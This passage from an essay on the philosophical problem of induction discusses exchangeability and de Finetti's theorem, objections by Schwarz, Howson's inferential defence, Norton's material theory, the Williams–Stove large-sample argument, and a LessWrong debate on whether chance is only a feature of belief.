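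Still, people can see that a bird is black without reading its tag, whereas they need the tag to tell that it is blight. This may be a good reason to prefer "black", but it is a fact about human eyesight and doesn't follow from the symmetry.

### Does this concede scepticism?

Schwarz's main objection is simpler and does not need invented properties. A person can coherently start out confident that she will see 100 black ravens and then a white one, even if she has no reason to think so. After seeing the 100 black ravens, she will expect the next one to be white.

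Even slight confidence in the pattern greatly changes her prediction. Suppose she gives the pattern a prior probability of 0.01, and otherwise treats the ravens as exchangeable, with every possible number of black ravens equally probable. After seeing 100 black ravens, she gives the next one a 0.49 probability of being black, compared with 0.99 if she had ruled out the pattern from the start. If she had given the pattern a prior probability of 0.1, the probability that the next raven is black would be 0.08.

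Schwarz directs the objection at the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who defends de Finetti's answer. Skyrms points out that weaker symmetries, such as partial exchangeability, also lead to learning. He adds that anyone whose beliefs are exchangeable in some terms, even "blight" and "whack", will expect past frequencies in those terms to continue. Schwarz accepts both points but thinks they don't explain why seeing 100 black ravens should make us confident that the next is black.

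Schwarz mentions a practical reason to have a symmetry of this kind. A thousand ravens can have about 10^301 color sequences, and nobody could store a separate probability for each. If beliefs are exchangeable, a few numbers may be enough. This could explain why creatures like us reason inductively, but a person who thinks in terms of blight would need just as little memory.

For Schwarz, the problem of induction is to explain why it would be irrational to become confident, given all our evidence, that the sun will explode before tomorrow. He expects Skyrms to reply that someone who did this would be irrational only from our point of view, and that they could say the same about us. Schwarz calls this reply capitulation and considers it inductive scepticism.

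A subjectivist can accept the description but reject the word "capitulation". De Finetti's answer is an account of what each person's own judgments commit her to. Most people judge ravens exchangeable with respect to color, so their own judgments give them a reason to expect a black raven next. But if someone asks why she should make that judgment, the subjectivist has no argument that she is bound to accept. Schwarz is right that the theory agrees with Hume on that question.

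Colin Howson proposed a different defense in 2000. He thought that Bayesians could justify the step from prior to posterior without justifying the prior, just as a logician can approve of a deduction without vouching for its premises. Samir Okasha and Marc Lange object that everything depends on the prior. In *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, de Canson (2025) thinks this objection misses Howson's point, which was about how to change opinions and not about which opinions to have, but finds a different fault in his defense.

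One version of conditionalization forbids a person to combine a prior with a posterior that doesn't match it, but doesn't require her to keep the prior. Howson needs the stronger rule that anyone who has the prior *ought* to adopt the matching posterior. De Canson argues that nobody can justify this rule independently of the prior. The raven example makes this plausible. The rule implies that someone who was confident of the pattern ought to expect a white raven after 100 black ones, but it is hard to see why she ought to if she never had a reason for that confidence.

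One of Schwarz's readers suggested Solomonoff induction, in which the prior gives some probability to every pattern a computer program could generate, and more to patterns that shorter programs can generate. Schwarz thinks this may be a real solution but is not fully convinced. He has yet to see a careful version that avoids assuming that we can describe the world as a string of properties suitable for prediction, which is the point at issue with "blight".

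### Norton's local facts

According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, the philosopher John Norton replaces a single principle of uniformity with many local ones. Each gives us a reason to believe that a sample is representative of a particular population, though further evidence could defeat that reason.

This fits how people reason about different properties. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of a metal expects other samples to melt at the same temperature, but an ornithologist who has weighed one bird does not expect the others to weigh the same. Their expectations come from what they know about metals and birds, not from the bare fact that the individuals are interchangeable.

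A Bayesian can include such facts in her prior. If she knows that birds of this species on one island are nearly always the same color, she should give high probabilities to the counts 0 and 4. Norton's view also gives her a reason to prefer "black" to "blight", because biologists know of mechanisms that give related birds the same color but none that make them all blight.

But these facts are general too, and people learned them from a limited number of cases. Norton accepts that further inductions must support them, each relying on other local facts. His account explains why a particular inference is reasonable for someone who already knows a lot, but it will not satisfy a sceptic who doubts all the local facts at once.

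### Most large samples resemble their population

Donald Williams in 1947 and David Stove in 1986 argued that arithmetic is enough to answer Hume. Suppose an island has a million birds. Whatever proportion of them is black, about 99.8% or more of all possible samples of 1,000 birds come within five percentage points of it. Williams said that such samples *match* the population. His argument, applied to a sample in which 70% are black, is:

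1. Most large samples match their population.
2. This is a large sample, so it probably matches its population.
3. In this sample, 70% of the birds are black.
4. So probably about 70% of the population is black.

Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend the argument with the example of a barrel of 100 balls, 99 of them red. They say we should be 99% confident that the next ball drawn will be red. They compare taking a sample to drawing from a huge barrel that contains every possible sample, most of which match the population.

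Step 2 depends on the symmetry. The proportion of samples that match equals the probability that this sample matches only if we have no reason to distinguish it from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Williams tacitly assumed exchangeability, meaning that the probability stays the same when individuals are permuted.

Critics noticed that this argument was missing something, but they usually said it needed a random sample. Marcus Giaquinto imagined that many ravens are not black and live in remote regions where they are hard to spot. Most possible samples would still match the population, but ours probably would not. Campbell and Franklin answer that the mere possibility of bias is no reason to expect it. Someone who decides to take ball number 85 from the barrel should still be 99% confident that it is red, unless she has reason to think this ball is different.

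Campbell and Franklin are right that nobody needs a lottery, as Iglesias and colleagues also held. But someone who has no reason to think ball 85 is different, and sets its probability accordingly, is judging the balls exchangeable. Their reply therefore makes the assumption of exchangeability reasonable in many cases, but it doesn't show that arithmetic can replace that assumption.

Step 4 does not follow even with exchangeability. Suppose the reasoner considers all descriptions of the million birds equally probable. The birds are exchangeable for her, so before looking she is at least 99.8% confident that her sample of 1,000 will match the population. Then all 1,000 turn out to be black. She still expects half of the other 999,000 to be black, so she is practically certain that the sample does not match. She was confident of a match only because she expected about half the sample to be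 black.

Stove saw that Williams had ignored this effect of learning the sample proportion. Its strength depends on the count prior. If the counts are equally probable and all the birds in a sample of only 100 are black, the probability that the sample proportion is within five percentage points of the population proportion is 0.99. If 50 are black, it is about 0.69. Patrick Maher made the general point that, other things being equal, samples with a proportion near 0 or 1 are more likely to match the population than those with a proportion near 1/2.

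Stove replied that he needed only one inductive inference that is necessarily rational, and gave examples. Maher answered that the examples rely on hidden assumptions about the prior. Henderson, following Ian Hacking, describes the mistake as a shift in the meaning of "high probability". A method that is usually right over many samples need not make its conclusion credible once we have seen a particular sample.

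Campbell and Franklin also argue that anyone who accepts inferences from random samples must accept the same inferences without randomization. This is a fair reply to critics who ask only for random sampling. But random sampling does not repair step 4, because a reasoner who considers all descriptions equally probable draws the same conclusion from 1,000 black birds whether or not they were picked at random.

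### Can belief explain chance?

Laplace assumed an unknown chance behind the observations. If there really is a stable chance that each raven is black, it might explain why earlier ravens are a guide to later ones. De Finetti instead started with exchangeable beliefs and derived the chance from them.

Herrmann, ben_levinstein and Mohseni (2025) defend this view in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that draws on Skyrms. They object to defining chance as a long-run frequency, because some events happen only once and nobody observes an infinite run. They also distrust *propensities*, physical tendencies to produce certain outcomes, because these seem to add a mysterious force to physics. They ask instead what role chance plays in our reasoning and whether something else could play it.

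Exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence can justify expecting unobserved outcomes to resemble observed ones. By de Finetti's theorem, these beliefs give the same probabilities as uncertainty about an unknown chance, both before and after a person learns new outcomes. So a doctor who says that a treatment has a 60% chance of success may have started with exchangeable beliefs about patients and seen enough of them that her probabilities now match those of someone almost sure that the chance is near 0.6. She need not be describing a hidden property of the drug.

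Several readers objected. One, TAG, argued that chances could exist both in our beliefs and in the world, so showing that they exist in our beliefs does not rule them out in the world. TAG and another reader, quiet_NaN, thought the post should not have set quantum mechanics aside. According to quiet_NaN, a face-down card is uncertain only to the player, but the result of a quantum measurement is uncertain in itself unless we make the theory more complicated.

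In reply, Herrmann agreed that the theorem does not rule out real chances and that some versions of quantum mechanics include them. He said the theorem shows only that we don't need them for ordinary statistical reasoning. This claim is weaker than the one in the post's title and easier to defend.

A reader called cubefox raised a different problem. We can say, "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high", which would be a contradiction if probability were just our degree of belief. De Finetti's theorem suggests an answer. As Zabell explains, someone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence is certain that the frequency will approach some limit, and the unknown chance can stand for that limit. She can therefore be wrong about it. But cubefox also complained that subjective probability lets someone give a perfectly symmetrical coin a 10% chance of heads, and the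 theorem doesn't rule that out.

Cole Wyeth, another reader, pointed out that the theorem fails for finite sequences. Herrmann answered that the infinite case is a good approximation to a very large finite one. A simpler reply for four birds is that the reasoner is learning about an unknown count, which is an ordinary fact about the birds, so she needs no chance, either in the world or in her own thinking.

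Appealing to chances does not answer Hume's problem of induction. If a chance is only a way of representing exchangeable beliefs, nobody can cite it as an independent reason for having those beliefs. Someone who believes that chances are real can cite them as a reason for her beliefs, but she has to learn from past cases that a chance is stable, and Hume would ask why she expects it to stay the same.
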